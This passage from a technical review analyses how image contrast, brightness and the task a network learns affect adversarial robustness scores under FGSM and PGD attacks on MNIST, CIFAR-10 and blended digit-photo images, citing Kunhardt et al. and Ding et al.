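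They suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other useful details easier for a network to recognise, but much of the effect has a simpler explanation. Halving the contrast halves every difference between pictures but leaves the attacker's budget unchanged. A network could restore the original contrast by doubling those differences, but this would also double the attack. An attack of 2/255 on a half-contrast digit is therefore as strong as one of 4/255 on a normal digit. On this account, changing the contrast changes the effective budget, so contrast experiments provide little evidence about the complexity of the pictures.

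Doubling the contrast is less exact, because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. Most pixels in digit images are already close to one of these limits, which may be why digits gained so little. Photographs lose detail when bright and dark areas reach the limits. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 74.6% at normal contrast to 72.2% at double contrast. Robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mostly rose with contrast, but at 16/255 the high-contrast networks sometimes did worse than the normal ones. On ImageNet, the attacks reduced undefended accuracy to below 5% at every setting, so the results show no reliable trend.

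Brightness can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues lightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Ordinary accuracy stayed almost constant, but robust accuracy after PGD training varied widely. Two datasets of the same objects could therefore get different robustness scores because of how the photos were taken or processed.

### Digits and objects in the same picture

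In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) kept the images the same and changed what networks were trained to recognise in them. They enlarged MNIST digits to 32×32 and copied them into three colour channels to match CIFAR-10's format. They then averaged each digit with a random photograph and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object in the photograph.

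The team used three designs: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each design and dataset, they trained 20 networks from matching sets of random starting weights. They attacked each network with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and calculated the score

R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) · ∫ f(ε) dε, taken from ε = 0 to 0.3

where f(ε) is accuracy under an attack of size ε. Dividing by f(0), the clean accuracy, stops a network from scoring well merely because it was more accurate to begin with. A network that never lost accuracy would score 1.

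The table gives the average scores at the end of training, except that LeNet's score for digits in blends may come from halfway through.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

Digits scored four to nine times as high as photographs, although both kinds of image had 3,072 pixel values. Digits scored higher at every stage of training that the team tested, except for a tie for ResNet-50 after one pass through the data. For the fully connected network, longer training widened the gap, as its score on digits rose from 0.272 to 0.313 between the first and last pass while its score on photographs fell from 0.087 to 0.034.

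On the blended pictures, networks that named the digit scored about three to six and a half times as high as networks that named the object. Both tasks used images with the same statistics, so a difference in images alone can't explain the gap. But the experiment does not completely separate the task from the image statistics, because changing the task also changes which part of the picture the network needs. The digit consists of thick, bright strokes, while the object has varied shapes and textures, and the pixel values of the two parts are very different.

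Ding and colleagues give a mathematical example that does separate them. Take images of uniform random static. One task is to say whether a particular pixel is brighter than ½. An attacker can change the answer only if that pixel is within ε of ½, which is true of a share 2ε of the images, or 6% at 8/255. The other task is to say whether the average brightness of the whole image is above ½. By their bound, an attacker can change the answer on at least

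1 − 1/(4nε²)

of the images, or 92% at CIFAR-10's size. The average brightness of static is almost always very close to ½, and the attacker can shift it by the full ε. Both tasks have a perfect classifier on clean images and use exactly the same images, yet one is far more vulnerable.

Kunhardt and colleagues also report that digits were less robust in blends than on their own, and attribute the drop to the more complex image. Reduced contrast could also explain it. Averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast, which doubles the effective strength of every attack on it. If attacks above 0.3 left almost no accuracy, this alone would halve the score. The measured scores fell by a factor of 1.9 to 2.1, so if that assumption holds, the distracting photograph probably had little additional effect. A fairer test would compare the blends with digits on a plain grey background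 at the same reduced contrast.

Robustness depended mostly on the images and task a network had learned last, and earlier training on the other dataset had little effect. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and then retrained on digits scored 0.503 for LeNet and 0.569 for ResNet-50, close to the scores of networks trained only on digits. LeNets trained on digits and then on photographs scored 0.109, barely above the 0.097 of those trained only on photographs.

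### What FGSM leaves uncertain

Kunhardt and colleagues chose FGSM because it was fast and fooled their networks, and they left open whether a stronger attack would change the results. A stronger attack probably would change the MNIST results, since PGD found many errors on undefended digit networks that FGSM missed.

PGD results from other networks give a very rough estimate of the correction. Accuracy on MNIST was 18% at a budget of 0.1 and 1% at 0.3. If accuracy fell linearly between these points, the score would be about 0.26, half of LeNet's 0.521. On CIFAR-10, the attack in the bit-plane paper had reduced accuracy to zero by a budget of 8/255, which would give a score of about 0.05, also half of LeNet's. The ratio of the digit score to the photograph score would stay near five, so digits still seem more robust, even though the individual scores are probably too high.

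The gap between tasks in the blended pictures is less certain, because no one can estimate it from other papers' attacks in this way. The score is also unreliable near the bottom of its range. The smallest attack size the team tried was 0.0125, and they joined the measured accuracies with straight lines. A network that lost all its accuracy at that size would still score 0.021. The fully connected network scored 0.023 when naming objects in blends, so its true robustness could be much lower than the table suggests.

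### From pixel values back to clothing and photographs

Ding and colleagues' transformations isolate the distribution of pixel values better than any other experiment here, because they keep the labels and the number of pixels fixed. Saturation at level 8 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 35 points. The gap between adversarially trained networks for clothing and photographs was at least 32 points at equal budgets, so differences in pixel values can produce a gap that large. We can't conclude from this that they do, because clothing pictures differ from saturated photographs in having black backgrounds but many shades of grey within each item.

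Contrast alone can't explain the whole gap in undefended networks. The standard deviation of pixel values is roughly 0.35 in Fashion-MNIST and 0.25 in CIFAR-10. If the change needed per pixel value to fool a network grew in proportion to contrast, it would be about 1.4 times as large for clothing as for photographs, but the measured ratios were 3.8 to 7.4. Ding and colleagues reported robust accuracy only for adversarially trained networks, so their experiments don't show whether other features of the pixel values explain the rest of the gap.

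Class overlap is an even less promising explanation for this gap, although it helps to explain why clothing is harder than digits. In the 2020 bit-plane tests, undefended networks had almost the same clean accuracy on clothing and photographs. By that crude measure, the classes overlap about equally, yet the photographs were much easier to attack. Retraining with the shirt, T-shirt, pullover and coat classes merged would measure the effect of overlap on clothing more directly.

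The task is the hardest factor to isolate, because networks trained on clothing images never have to find a small object in a busy scene. Researchers could at least remove the difference in pixel values by converting CIFAR-10 to greyscale 28×28 images and adjusting the tones of the clothing images to match. If they then trained the same network design on both sets, any remaining gap in vulnerability would have to come from shapes, textures, backgrounds and labels.
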